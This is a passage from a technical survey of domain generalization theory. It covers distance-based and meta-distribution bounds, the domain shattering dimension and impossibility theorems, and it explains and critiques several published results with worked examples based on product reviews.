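Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, prove a bound for arbitrary targets that contains no $\epsilon$. It uses the 1-Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, then for every choice of weights $\pi$

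$$R_U(h)\le\sum_i\pi_iR_{D_i}(h)+K\,W_1(U,D_\pi).$$

The proof uses the condition on the loss to bound the difference between the risks on $U$ and on $D_\pi$, then uses the mixture identity to replace the risk on $D_\pi$ with the weighted source risks.

The condition on the loss covers changes in the input while the label stays the same. For the theorem to hold, the distance must also account for changes in the label. Otherwise, a target with familiar inputs and reversed labels would be at distance zero.

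Unlike the other distances, $W_1$ depends on how similar a new input is to known ones. Suppose $b$, $a$ and $c$ lie on a line at 0, 1 and 1.1, and a change of label adds 1 to the distance. The hypothesis that outputs the smaller of the position and 1 makes no errors on the sources, and $K=1$. If $c$ has the label 1, the nearest mixture to "$c$ only" is $D_1$. Nine tenths of its probability moves by 0.1, and the remaining tenth moves by 1.1 and changes its label, so the bound is $0.09+0.21=0.30$. If $c$ has the label 0, every mixture is at distance 1.1 and the bound is useless, as it should be, because the hypothesis is always wrong on $c$. The learner needs the label of $c$ to know which case applies, so the whole distance term, labels included, remains unobservable.

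| Bound | Targets covered | What requires target data |
|---|---|---|
| Albuquerque and colleagues | any | the weights $\pi$, $\gamma$ and the labelling term |
| Dayal and colleagues | any | the weights $\pi$, $\gamma$ and $\bar\lambda$ |
| Chen and colleagues | mixtures only | the lowest achievable risk on the target, and whether it is a mixture |
| Yeom and colleagues | any | the distance to a mixture, including labels |

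Yeom and colleagues also treat each source in turn as the target. For this case, they separate differences in label frequencies from differences between inputs with the same label. This is an improvement in the running example, where inputs with label 1 are always $a$ and inputs with label 0 are always $b$, so the sources are identical within each label. Differences in label frequencies matter only for labels on which the model makes errors, so the bound is 0 for the error-free rule.

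The training method accordingly pulls each encoded input towards the average of the encoded inputs with the same label in the other sources, which would not merge $a$ and $b$. But the theorem that uses this training loss to bound $W_1$ also adds the diameter of the whole encoded space to the bound. $W_1$ between two distributions in that space can never exceed the diameter, so the bound is no tighter than the diameter alone.

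The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. The method averaged 73.0% accuracy on four image collections, against 68.9% for ERM, with settings chosen using only the training domains. On *VLCS*, Yeom and colleagues recorded the training loss and the difference between target and source error every ten steps, and found a correlation of 0.69 between the two. Successive measurements from the same run are not independent, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the number of points suggests.

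A learner can get some idea of $\gamma$ by withholding each source in turn and measuring its distance to the mixtures of the others. The company could measure how far kitchen reviews are from book reviews and, with more sources, how this distance varies between kinds of product. These measurements are relevant to travel reviews only if travel differs from the known kinds of product in much the same way as they differ from each other.

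## Guarantees for a new domain drawn at random

One can relate travel to the known products precisely by assuming that the source and target domains are drawn independently from one meta-distribution. The target may then lie far outside the hull of the sources and even contain inputs that no source produces.

### Sampling domains, then examples

These guarantees assume that the $k$ training domains are drawn independently from a meta-distribution $\mathcal P$, and that the target domain is one more draw from $\mathcal P$. Each training domain provides $n$ labelled examples, drawn independently from it. In *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017) credit this model to Baxter, who introduced it in 1997.

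The main example is flow cytometry, which measures properties of the individual cells in a blood sample. Each patient is a domain, each cell is an input, and the label indicates whether the cell is of the type the pathologist needs, such as a lymphocyte. Laboratories keep records of past patients whose cells experts have labeled. The next patient is plausibly another draw from the same population, but this is less clear for the next kind of product in a shop.

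The simplest quantity to bound is the average risk over new domains, $\bar R(h)=\mathbb E_{D\sim\mathcal P}\,R_D(h)$. By the mixture identity, it equals the risk of $h$ on the average domain, which mixes all possible domains in the proportions given by $\mathcal P$. Drawing one example from each of many random domains therefore gives an i.i.d. sample from the average domain, so standard learning theory applies.

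### A predictor with the target's inputs as context

Blanchard and colleagues build a predictor $f(P_X,x)$ that takes both the input $x$ and the domain's whole input distribution $P_X$, estimated from an unlabelled sample. Experts do something similar when they sort a patient's cells by looking at a plot of all of them, because a cell's position relative to the others is informative. If the sample consists of comments on rooms and breakfasts, such a predictor could learn to treat "It put me to sleep" as praise. The target is still unseen by the definition used here, since its inputs arrive only when the model is in use and nobody retrains the model on them.

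The method compares two examples by multiplying the similarity of their inputs by the similarity of their domains:

$$\kappa\big((P,x),(P',x')\big)=\kappa_{\text{dom}}(P,P')\,\kappa_{\text{in}}(x,x').$$

A labelled cell thus has more influence on predictions for a new patient's cells if it came from a patient with a similar blood sample. If $\kappa_{\text{dom}}$ is always 1, the method reduces to training on the pooled data. If it is 0 for every pair of different domains, each source gets its own model, and none of these models applies to a new domain.

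When a domain's input distribution determines its labelling rule, Blanchard and colleagues prove that the best predictor of this form does as well on almost every new domain as the best predictor built for that domain. In their example, the points lie on randomly rotated ellipses, and a point's label depends on which side of the long axis it falls. The unlabelled points are enough to find the axis. Their method improved with more domains and more examples, while a model trained on the pooled data did no better than guessing. The condition can fail. If a shop reverses its rating scale, its review texts may stay exactly the same, so no predictor could infer the reversal from them.

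Their bound holds for all predictors $f$ up to a chosen size at once. With the constants collected in $A$, it says that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\big|\text{average training loss of }f-\bar R(f)\big|\le A\left[\Big(\frac{\log k+\log(1/\delta)}n\Big)^{a/2}+\sqrt{\frac{1+\log(1/\delta)}k}\,\right],$$

where $a$ is at most 1 and equals 1 for Gaussian-type similarities between domains. The term with $n$ comes from estimating the sources' input distributions, and it contains $\log k$ because all $k$ estimates have to be good at the same time. The other term depends only on the number of domains. With ten sources, 1,000 examples from each and $\delta=0.05$, the terms in the bracket are about 0.07 and 0.63. A million examples per source would lower the 0.07 to 0.002 and leave the 0.63 as it is. In this bound, $\bar R(f)$ also assumes that the predictor receives the target's exact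 input distribution, so the unlabelled sample has to be large as well.

In experiments on real data, Blanchard and colleagues varied the number of training domains and the number of examples per domain. For flow cytometry, they trained on data from 5 to 20 people and tested on data from 10 others. Adding people while keeping the number of cells per person fixed lowered the error rate, and the method beat pooling in nearly every setting. It also beat pooling in predicting the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings and in matching radio signals to satellites. In all these tests, the test domains were drawn at random from the same collection as the training domains, so the assumption of a common meta-distribution held by design. For flow cytometry, they also kept only the two cell types whose proportions were consistent across people, which made the domains more alike.

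### Ten passes still allow a 26% failure rate

A predictor with low average risk can still fail completely on some domains, but the low average limits how many. The share of domains with an error above 30% is at most the average error divided by 0.3, so if the average error is 5%, at most 17% of domains exceed that level.

Counting domains gives a more direct guarantee. Say that a model passes on a domain if its error there is below some tolerance, and let $p$ be the share of domains, weighted by $\mathcal P$, on which it fails. Test one fixed model on $k$ random domains that played no part in its training. The probability that it passes on all of them is $(1-p)^k$. If it does pass on all of them, one can conclude with 95% confidence that

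$$p\le1-0.05^{1/k},$$

because a model with a larger $p$ would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so.

| Random domains, all passed | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Unlimited data from each domain would not change this table, because the formula depends only on the number of domains. One failure among ten domains raises the limit from 26% to 39%.

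Estimating the full distribution of a model's risk requires more domains. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves a uniform bound covering the probability that a model's risk on a random domain is at most $t$, for every $t$. The bound assumes good estimates of the risk within each source domain. Even for one fixed model, a standard inequality requires 738 domains to estimate all these probabilities to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Distinguishing a failure rate of 45% from one of 50% takes many more domains than catching a model that fails on one domain in twenty, which is likely to fail at least once in 59 tests.

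### Choosing the model from the same domains

The table does not apply to a model chosen *because* it passes on the sources. If 1,000 models each fail on half of all domains, independently of one another, a given model passes on ten random domains with probability 1/1024. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 passes on all ten is about 62%, and a learner who picks that model will still have one that fails on half of all domains.

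For a finite set of $N$ models, we can require $N(1-p)^k\le0.05$, which keeps the combined chance of a lucky pass to at most 5%. With $N=1000$, ten passes then leave a possible failure rate of 63%, and bringing it below 5% takes 194 domains instead of 59. The number of domains required grows only with the logarithm of $N$, but most classes of models are infinite, so we need another way to measure their size.

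The learner must also estimate the risk on every source from a finite sample. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) proves that enough domains, with enough examples from each, suffice for any meta-distribution if the class meets a uniform-convergence condition both across domains and within each domain. The proof reserves half of the allowed failure probability $\delta$ for the draw of domains and divides the other half equally among the sources. Sample sizes usually depend on the logarithm of the allowed failure probability, so doubling the number of sources barely changes how many examples each needs.

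*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) derives conditions on the number of examples per domain and concludes that this number cannot be arbitrarily small, even with unlimited domains. This is true for guarantees on the share of domains where a model fails, because single examples cannot distinguish a model that errs on a quarter of the inputs in every domain from one that is always wrong in a quarter of the domains. It is not true for guarantees on the average risk of an ordinary hypothesis, which need only one example per domain, as shown above.

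### The domain shattering dimension

Dwork, Hu and Shao measure the size of an infinite class in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*. They consider a family of possible domains, a tolerance $\tau$ and a margin $\alpha$ (not the order of a Rényi divergence here). Their only assumption about how the domains are related is that one hypothesis in the class has an error of at most $\tau-\alpha$ on every domain that $\mathcal P$ can produce. The class is learnable if, for some finite $k$ and $n$, a learner can output a hypothesis $\hat h$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training data,

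$$\Pr_{D\sim\mathcal P}\big[R_D(\hat h)>\tau\big]\le p,$$

for every meta-distribution that satisfies the assumption. The smallest such $k$ is the *domain sample complexity*.

A set of domains is *shattered* if, for every subset, some hypothesis has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ on all domains in the subset (a pass) and above $\tau$ on all the others (a failure). The *domain shattering dimension* $g$ is the size of the largest shattered set. It adapts the VC dimension by replacing inputs with domains and labels with passes and failures.

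In the running example, let $\tau=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.1$, so an error below 0.2 is a clear pass and an error above 0.3 is a failure.

| Rule | Error on $D_1$ | Error on $D_2$ | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | pass, fail |
| Always 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | fail, pass |
| 1 at $a$, 0 at $b$ | 0 | 0 | pass, pass |
| 0 at $a$, 1 at $b$ | 1 | 1 | fail, fail |

The four rules shatter $\{D_1,D_2\}$, so the dimension is 2, and a rule that passes on $D_1$ may pass or fail on $D_2$. In a family of domains where $a$ always has a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, the correct rule passes on every domain, while its reverse and both constant rules fail on every domain. Each rule's result on one domain therefore determines its result on all the others, and the dimension falls to 1, although the class of rules has not changed.

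The margin and the fixed tolerance exclude differences in error that do not matter. If every hypothesis has an error of 1% or 5% on every domain, the errors may form complicated patterns, but all of them are within a tolerance of 30%, so the learner needs no training domains. The fat-shattering dimension, an older measure, would count these patterns because it allows a different threshold for each domain.

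### How many domains are enough

Like worst-source training, the algorithm of Dwork and colleagues chooses the hypothesis with the lowest training error on its worst source. They also show why pooled ERM can fail here. Suppose one hypothesis has an error of 0.3 on every domain, and another has no errors on half of the domains and an error of 0.5 on the other half. Pooled ERM selects the second because its average error is 0.25, but that hypothesis exceeds a tolerance of 0.3 on about half of new domains.

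For worst-source training, they prove that the failure rate on new domains is at most of order

$$p=O\Big(\frac{g\log^2k+\log(1/\delta)}k\Big),$$

provided that the training errors are accurate enough and the best hypothesis leaves room for the remaining inaccuracy. The proof extends the counting argument. Imagine a second sample of $k$ domains. A hypothesis that fails on more than a share $p$ of all domains will usually fail on more than $pk/2$ of these. Since the order of the $2k$ domains is random, the probability that none of the failures falls among the $k$ actual sources is at most $(1-p/4)^k$. It remains to multiply by the number of pass-and-fail patterns that the class can produce on $2k$ domains. A lemma by Alon and colleagues limits this number to $(2k)^{O(g\log2k)}$, which takes the place of $N$ above and leads to the factor $\log^2k$.

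*Rural Readiness* also allows hypotheses to fail on a small share of the source domains and proves a bound that holds for all such hypotheses at once. The bound limits each hypothesis's failure rate separately, so two hypotheses that satisfy it may fail on different new domains.

No learner can do much better in general. The lower-bound proof by Dwork and colleagues pairs each of the $g$ shattered domains with a copy that has reversed labels and is diluted with inputs that every hypothesis labels correctly. With $\tau=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.1$, any hypothesis has an error of at least 0.22 on one member of each pair. A coin flip decides which member of the pair exists. A learner who has not seen that member can only guess which one it is, so reaching a failure rate of $p$ takes at least $g/(16p)$ domains. This bound applies to the enlarged family and to a tolerance slightly below $\tau$. On the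 original family, the dimension may be large even if no training data are needed. For instance, if the domains share no inputs, a learner who knows the family can choose the best rule for each domain in advance.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the dimension $g$ is at most of order $d\log(1/\alpha)$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, so every class learnable on one domain is also learnable in this sense, given enough domains. They also prove that some classes reach this order. Threshold rules on a line have $d=1$, but the paper's construction gives at least four shattered domains for a margin of 1% and seven for a margin of 0.1%.

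The VC dimension can imply an impractically large number of training domains. A linear classifier on the roughly 4,000 words in the Amazon experiments has $d\approx4000$, so for a failure rate of 5%, $d/p$ is 80,000 kinds of product, before constants and logarithms. The true requirement is probably far lower, because kinds of review resemble each other. Suppose every domain is close to one of a few prototype domains, meaning that no hypothesis with an error within the tolerance on either changes its error by more than $\alpha/2$ between them. Then $g$ is at most the number of prototypes. But the company would have to know the whole family of domains to verify this, and Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that the dimension is generally hard to compute. They also leave open whether unlabelled inputs from the target, which the predictor of Blanchard and colleagues uses, could reduce the number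 of domains needed.

### A bound based on curvature

*Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* returns to the average risk. Its bound on $\bar R(h)$ adds four terms to the average training loss. Two of them are Rademacher complexities, which measure how well the class can fit random signs. One uses the examples within each source, and the other uses the sources themselves. The remaining terms reflect chance in drawing the examples and the domains, and are of order

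$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{(C-1)\log(2/\delta)}{kK}}.$$

$C$ is the largest value of $d_2(D\|\nu)$ over all possible targets $D$, where $\nu$ is the average domain and $d_2$ is the exponential of the Rényi divergence of order 2. $K$ is a lower bound on the curvature of the space into which an encoder maps the inputs.

The theorem uses curvature because a limit on density ratios also limits distances when $K$ is positive. Every domain is within $\sqrt{2(C-1)/K}$ of $\nu$ in Wasserstein distance, so any two domains are at most twice that far apart. Under the theorem's conditions on the loss, a hypothesis's risks on two domains differ by at most the distance between them. Replacing one of the $k$ sources therefore changes the average source risk by at most $2\sqrt{2(C-1)/K}/k$. The smaller this change is, the closer the average is likely to be to its expected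 value.

The theorem assumes a common labelling rule, positive curvature and a finite $C$. The assumption about $C$ is the hardest to check, because $C$ depends on the most unusual possible target. If $\mathcal P$ draws $D_1$ and $D_2$ equally often, $C=1.64$. If one draw in a hundred is instead "$c$ only", $C$ rises to 100 and the last term becomes about twelve times as large, even though ten sources would usually not include such a domain. Because the loss lies between 0 and 1, replacing one source changes the average by at most $1/k$, so the geometric argument improves on this bound only if the curvature is high enough that $K>8(C-1)$.

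In experiments on *PACS* and two other image collections, the encoder placed images on spheres, where a smaller radius means higher curvature. Higher curvature usually reduced the gap between target error and training error, except when photographs were the target. Adding source domains also usually reduced the gap. But the gap can also shrink because a model fits its training data worse, so these results do not show that curvature improves accuracy on new domains.

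### A bound based on stability

Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, does without a meta-distribution and treats the sources and targets as fixed, different domains. A hypothesis has stability $\beta$ if replacing the data from any one source changes its average training loss by at most $\beta$. For losses between 0 and $M$, the claimed bound on the average target risk is

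$$\text{training loss}+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2kn}}+2\sqrt2\,M\,\bar d_{\text{JS}},$$

where $\bar d_{\text{JS}}$ is the average Jensen–Shannon distance between targets and sources, another measure of how much two distributions differ. The learner can compute the training loss but not $\bar d_{\text{JS}}$, and Zheng concedes that nothing can be done about this term without target data. It is also large. With $D_1$ as the only source and $D_2$ as the target, it is about 1.7 for $M=1$, more than the largest possible loss.

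The term with $\beta$ is wrong because the proof rescales the permitted deviation by $kn$ without rescaling the risk to match. Suppose there are 100 sources with one example each, and the loss on each example is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Replacing one source changes the average by at most 0.01, so $\beta=0.01$. The theorem then implies that the training loss has at most a 5% chance of falling more than 0.0012 below the true average of 0.5. The actual chance is 46%, since this happens whenever fewer than 50 of the 100 losses are 1. The standard inequality for this case has $M$ in place of $\beta$ and allows a deviation of 0.12. Zheng also applies the result to the hypothesis that training selects, but the proof covers only a hypothesis fixed in advance, so it doesn't account for training selecting a model whose loss is low by chance.

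### Which draws the guarantee covers

A failure rate of 5% applies to domains drawn at random from the meta-distribution $\mathcal P$, not to a particular domain such as travel reviews. If the company enters 20 new markets drawn from $\mathcal P$, it should expect about one failure, but the theory does not identify which market it will be. A guarantee for a particular target requires information about that target, such as its distance from the hull, and no guarantee is possible for an arbitrary target.

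The sources also have to be independent draws, so ten kinds of kitchen appliance can't stand in for ten random kinds of product. If the company has data on books and kitchen goods because they sell best, its sources come from a meta-distribution that favours popular products, but a new niche product does not. Dwork and colleagues motivate their work with the more serious case of transferring medical research from well-funded hospitals to remote communities that have no access to them. If only well-funded hospitals can supply data, the theorem covers other well-funded hospitals but not those communities.

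A weaker guarantee can still hold under a moderate mismatch, because the density-ratio argument also applies to distributions over domains. If no domain is more than $r$ times as probable among the company's actual targets as under $\mathcal P$, a failure rate of $p$ under $\mathcal P$ becomes at most $rp$. With $p=5\%$ and $r=4$, up to 20% of the new domains may fail. If the targets include a kind of domain that the sampling process could never have produced, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, however many sources the learner has.

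## Why an arbitrary new domain allows no guarantee

The density-ratio bound places no limit on the risk if the target produces only $c$. No other proof could give a limit either, because the training data fit two possible worlds in which the right answers for $c$ are opposite.

### Two worlds with the same training data

In both worlds, the sources are $D_1$ and $D_2$ from the running example, with $f(a)=1$ and $f(b)=0$, and the target produces only $c$. In one world $f(c)=1$, and in the other $f(c)=0$. Neither source ever produces $c$, so every training sample is exactly as likely in one world as in the other. A learner with the same data gives the same output $p$ at $c$, and under absolute loss its risks in the two worlds satisfy

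$$|p-1|+|p-0|\ge1.$$

In at least one world, the risk is therefore 1/2 or more. More data from the same sources do not help, and additional sources do not help unless one of them produces $c$. Unlabelled target data do not help either, because they do not include the label of $c$. Assuming a common labelling rule does not exclude either world, since each has one.

The same limit applies to a randomized learner. Its $p$ is a random variable with the same distribution in both worlds, and the inequality holds for the expected risks. Answering 0 or 1 with equal probability gives an expected risk of exactly 1/2 in both worlds, and no learner has a lower worst-case expected risk. With more labels, the worst case is higher. For ratings from 1 to 5 there are five worlds, and a learner's probabilities of being right in them sum to at most 1, so in some world it is wrong at least 80% of the time.

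The target may give a total probability $\rho$ to inputs that no source produces. Any labelling of these inputs has an opposite, and at each input a prediction's losses under the two labellings sum to at least 1. The two target risks therefore sum to at least $\rho$, so one of them is at least $\rho/2$. If 30% of a travel feed consists of such texts, no learner can guarantee an error rate below 15%. For the target with 1% of $c$, the limit is only 0.5%.

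A random learner's error rate is more predictable when there are many new inputs. If the learner flips a separate coin for each of 100 equally likely new inputs, its error rate on them lies between 40% and 60% with a probability of about 96%, whatever the true labels are. A deterministic learner has a worse worst case, because the training data fix its answers and some assignment of true labels to the new inputs makes every answer wrong.

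### A flawed model and a missing label

The two-worlds argument is stronger than Albuquerque and colleagues' remark that every fixed hypothesis has a high risk on some domain. For $h_1$, that domain is "$b$ only", where its risk is 1.

But this target depends on the model, and another model may do well on it. The rule "1 at $a$, 0 at $b$" makes no errors on "$b$ only", and a learner can find that rule because the sources contain labelled examples of $b$. In the two-worlds argument, the inputs are chosen first, and *every* learner then fails in one of the worlds. The Rényi lower bound of Mansour and colleagues also concentrates the target on one model's errors, but the learner there has no other model to choose.

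### Three ways of leaving the hull

A target domain can differ from every mixture of the source domains in the proportions of known inputs, in the inputs themselves, or in their labels. The table gives one example of each difference, with the risk of the error-free rule and of the smoothed distribution-weighted combination with equal weights.

| Target | What is new | Risk, error-free rule | Risk, weighted combination | Limit from source data |
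|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ only | proportions | 0 | 0.1 | 10/9 of the risk on $D_1$ |
| $c$ only | the input | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | none |
| $a$ and $b$ equally often, labels reversed | the labelling rule | 1 | 0.9 | none |

In the last row, the target's inputs are an equal-weight mixture of the sources' inputs. The target is still outside the hull, because $a$ has label 1 in every mixture of the sources but label 0 here. The two-worlds argument applies again, with one world keeping the sources' labelling rule and the other reversing it. Only the assumption that all domains share a labelling rule excludes the second world, and source data cannot confirm that assumption for a new domain.

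*Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta et al., 2023) draws the same line between known and new inputs, and also identifies targets that combine familiar parts in a new way. Suppose the sources include reviews of novels and hotels, but "It put me to sleep" appears only in the novel reviews. A hotel review with that sentence has two familiar parts, but the sources do not determine whether it is a complaint. Without further assumptions, such combinations can be as hard as entirely new inputs.

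With finite data, a rare known input can be as hard to label as a new one. A phrase that makes up one in a million source texts is a known input, but a sample of 10,000 reviews misses it 99% of the time. When the phrase is missing, the sample does not depend on its label, so on a target that consists of this phrase alone, the expected risks in the two worlds still sum to at least 0.99. The density-ratio bound is also weak here, because the ratio is a million.

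### What unlabelled target data reveal

Suppose the company obtains the texts from a new shop but none of the ratings. If only the proportions have changed, the learner can detect this from the texts and estimate the density ratio. If the feed contains new inputs, the company can see which ones they are and how often they occur, so it could estimate $\rho$ and pass those reviews to a person. But the company can't see the labels, and a reversed rating scale may not change the texts at all, as the previous section noted.

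The learner cannot even measure its existing model's accuracy on an arbitrary new domain. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy can be identified only if the source distribution, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine the target's label probabilities. No method of estimating accuracy therefore works for every kind of shift.

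A model's accuracy in a new domain depends on what stays the same between domains, as a medical example shows. At the source clinic, half the patients are ill, and 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy have a cough. At a new clinic, 68% of patients cough. If the probability of illness with or without a cough is the same at both clinics, as under a common labelling rule, then $0.68\times0.8+0.32\times0.2$, or about 61%, of the new patients are ill. If instead the illness has become more common but causes coughing as often as before, 80% are ill. A model that predicts illness for everyone is right about 61% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second, and unlabelled data from more patients cannot show which case holds.

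### The impossibility theorems of 2010

Someone might object that $c$ is an extreme case, and that target inputs close to the source inputs should be safe. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that this is not enough. Their learner receives labelled examples from one source and unlabelled examples from the target, which is more than a learner in domain generalization gets. It succeeds if, with high probability, its target error is close to that of the best hypothesis in a given class. They examine three assumptions:

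1. The source and target inputs have a small H-divergence, measured by the sets on which two hypotheses in the class disagree.
2. Some hypothesis in the class has a low error on both domains.
3. The two domains have a common labelling rule.

An older bound shows that the first two suffice together. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the third cannot replace either of them.

**Close inputs and a common rule.** Suppose 2,000 points on a line are numbered from left to right. The source draws uniformly from the odd-numbered points and labels them all 0, while the target draws uniformly from the even-numbered points. The class contains threshold rules, which output 1 to the left of some position and 0 to the right. Two such rules disagree exactly on an interval, so the H-divergence depends on how often each domain falls in an interval. Since odd and even points alternate, their counts in any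 interval differ by at most one. The divergence is therefore only $2\times1/1000=0.002$, and adding more points makes it arbitrarily small.

All the even points have label 1 in one world and label 0 in the other. Both worlds agree with the source on every point that the source produces, so in each world a single labelling rule holds for both source and target. The learner sees the same data in both worlds, so its target errors in the two worlds sum to 1. The theorem is that, for any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling gives a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. The choice of hypothesis class does not cause this failure, because in each world some threshold rule makes no errors on the target.

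"Close" here means only that threshold rules cannot distinguish the domains. Every target point is still new, and the density ratio is infinite. In the world where the labels alternate between 0 and 1, every threshold rule has a total error of at least 1 across the two domains, so the second assumption fails.

**A good joint hypothesis and a common rule.** The other construction keeps the second assumption and drops the first. The source covers the line from 0 to 1 almost evenly, with labels of 1 up to 0.97, 0 from there to 0.99, and 1 again after that. The target lies entirely in the last stretch, where its points alternate with the source's. In one world the target's labels are all 1, and always predicting 1 is wrong on 2% of the source and none of the target. In the other they are all 0, and a threshold at 0.97 is wrong on 1% of the source and none of the target. Each world therefore has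 a good joint hypothesis, but the two hypotheses give opposite answers on the target, and the learner can't know which one to use.

The same example shows that *reweighting*, a popular method that gives more weight to the source examples most similar to the target inputs, has no guarantee either. Here the most similar examples are those in the last stretch, which have the label 1, so reweighting leads to "always 1". Training on the unweighted source leads to the threshold at 0.97, which has the lower source error. The world determines which of the two methods labels every target example correctly, and the other method labels every one incorrectly.

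### Overlapping supports and small classes

Both constructions use target points that the source never produces, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that this isn't essential, since the source could give each of these points a tiny probability. The learner could then find out their labels, but the amount of data needed would depend on the number of points. They add that when the possible inputs far outnumber the examples, the same input rarely occurs in both samples, so almost any pattern of labels is consistent with a common rule.

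Two years later, Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* made this precise. It shows that the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even with strong assumptions about how source and target are related and a small class that contains a perfect rule for the target. Unlabelled data can still help when the assumptions are strong enough. The paper describes settings where most of the examples can be unlabelled target inputs, and the number of labelled source examples needed is only what the VC dimension normally requires.

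The same problem arises when an encoder makes the domains look alike. Suppose the source produces $a$ and $b$ equally often, the target produces two new inputs, $c$ and $d$, equally often, and the two inputs in each domain have different labels. An encoder can give $c$ the code of $a$ and $d$ the code of $b$, or the other way round. Both encoders make the domains identical and allow zero source error, but one leads to a target error of 0 and the other to an error of 1. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues) gives a simple counterexample of this sort. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) proposes a bound that measures how far the supports fail to overlap, which is the cause of the problem.

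*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists seven works with hardness results. Five of them prove impossibility, all for learners without target labels. The other two allow some labelled target examples and deal with estimation and sample sizes.

*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that restricting the possible labelling rules to a small class is also not enough for a guarantee. The result assumes infinitely many possible inputs and two labels. The learner knows the class and the correct label of every input in a finite training set, and has to recover the rule exactly. For any class of at least three rules and any number $M$, there are $M$ training inputs from which no learner can recover every rule in the class.

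The proof relies on the fact that, with three rules and two labels, at least two of the rules agree at each input. There are only three pairs of rules but infinitely many inputs, so some pair agrees on infinitely many of them. If $M$ of those inputs form the training set, the two rules are indistinguishable on it. For instance, one rule might label a review positive if it contains "excellent", and another if it contains "excellent" or "superb". The rules agree on every review without the word "superb", so even a million such reviews would not distinguish them.

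Classical no-free-lunch theorems rule out guarantees for a learner that must allow for every possible labelling. Here the learner may have only three labellings to consider, and the difficulty comes from which inputs are in the training set. Fixing those inputs can make guarantees possible. Yang and colleagues cite one such result for rules that a machine with at most $q$ internal states can compute by reading a string symbol by symbol. The labels of all strings up to length $2q-2$ determine such a rule on every longer string. A different ordering of the same strings can require far more training strings.

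Exact recovery is a strict standard, though. If "superb" appears in one target review in a thousand, confusing the two rules lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Yang and colleagues point out that allowing some error does not by itself remove the difficulty, because the training inputs still need some known relation to the target inputs. They are right, but unlike the two-worlds argument, a theorem about exact recovery does not imply a high risk.

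*Rural Readiness* studies a different obstacle, the difficulty of extracting information from a finite sample. It proves lower bounds on the number of examples needed when an adversary chooses the target. These bounds hold even if every classifier that meets the accuracy requirement on the sources makes no errors on the target, in which case the sources contain all the necessary information.

### Averaging over the possible worlds

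Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that worst-case analysis gives too much weight to hard but rare problems. They assume a known probability distribution over combinations of source, target and labelling rule, and judge a learner by its average target risk. The best learner predicts the most probable label for each target input, given everything it has observed.

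If $f(c)=1$ in 90% of the possible worlds that fit the data, this learner outputs 1 at $c$ and has an average risk of 0.1. If the two labels are equally probable, its average risk is 1/2, as in the worst case. Dong and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty by the entropy of the label, which is about 0.47 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second. They derive a lower bound on every learner's risk from Fano's inequality, which converts entropy into a minimum error rate. Unlimited source data do not remove this uncertainty, because they reveal the labelling rule only on the source's support.

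The objection applies to some extent to the alternating points, since few real labelling rules change at every step. It applies less to $c$, where not knowing the label is normal. The average is also only as reliable as the assumed distribution over worlds. Someone has to decide that $f(c)=1$ in 90% of them, and that figure can't be checked using the source data.

### Inputs outside a hull of inputs

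*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) seems to suggest that leaving the hull is both unavoidable and harmless. It defines interpolation as the case where a new input lies in the convex hull of the training *inputs*, and extrapolation as the case where it doesn't. It cites a theorem on points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point lies in the hull of $N$ earlier ones tends to 0 if $N$ is below $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 1 if it is above. For $d=100$, this threshold is about 11 trillion points.

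The same pattern appears in real images. Using randomly chosen features from a network trained on the ImageNet photographs, Balestriero and colleagues found that the share of ImageNet test images inside the hull of the training images fell from 90% with 10 features to 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. Because such models still do well on test images, the researchers conclude that extrapolating beyond the hull does not indicate poor generalization.

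That conclusion does not conflict with the theorems here, because they concern the convex hull of the source distributions, not of inputs. If the test images come from the same distribution as the training images, the target is a source and lies in the hull of distributions, even if every test image lies outside the hull of inputs. The learner can measure a model's risk on new images of this kind by withholding some source images from training, but no withheld source data contain $c$.

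Having inputs inside the hull of the training inputs does not give a guarantee either. Suppose $b$ is at 0 and $a$ is at 1 on a line, and the target produces only a new input at 0.5. No source produces this input, so both labels are possible and the two-worlds argument still applies. The target "$a$ only" is the reverse case, because its one input is in the training data but its distribution lies outside the hull of the source distributions.

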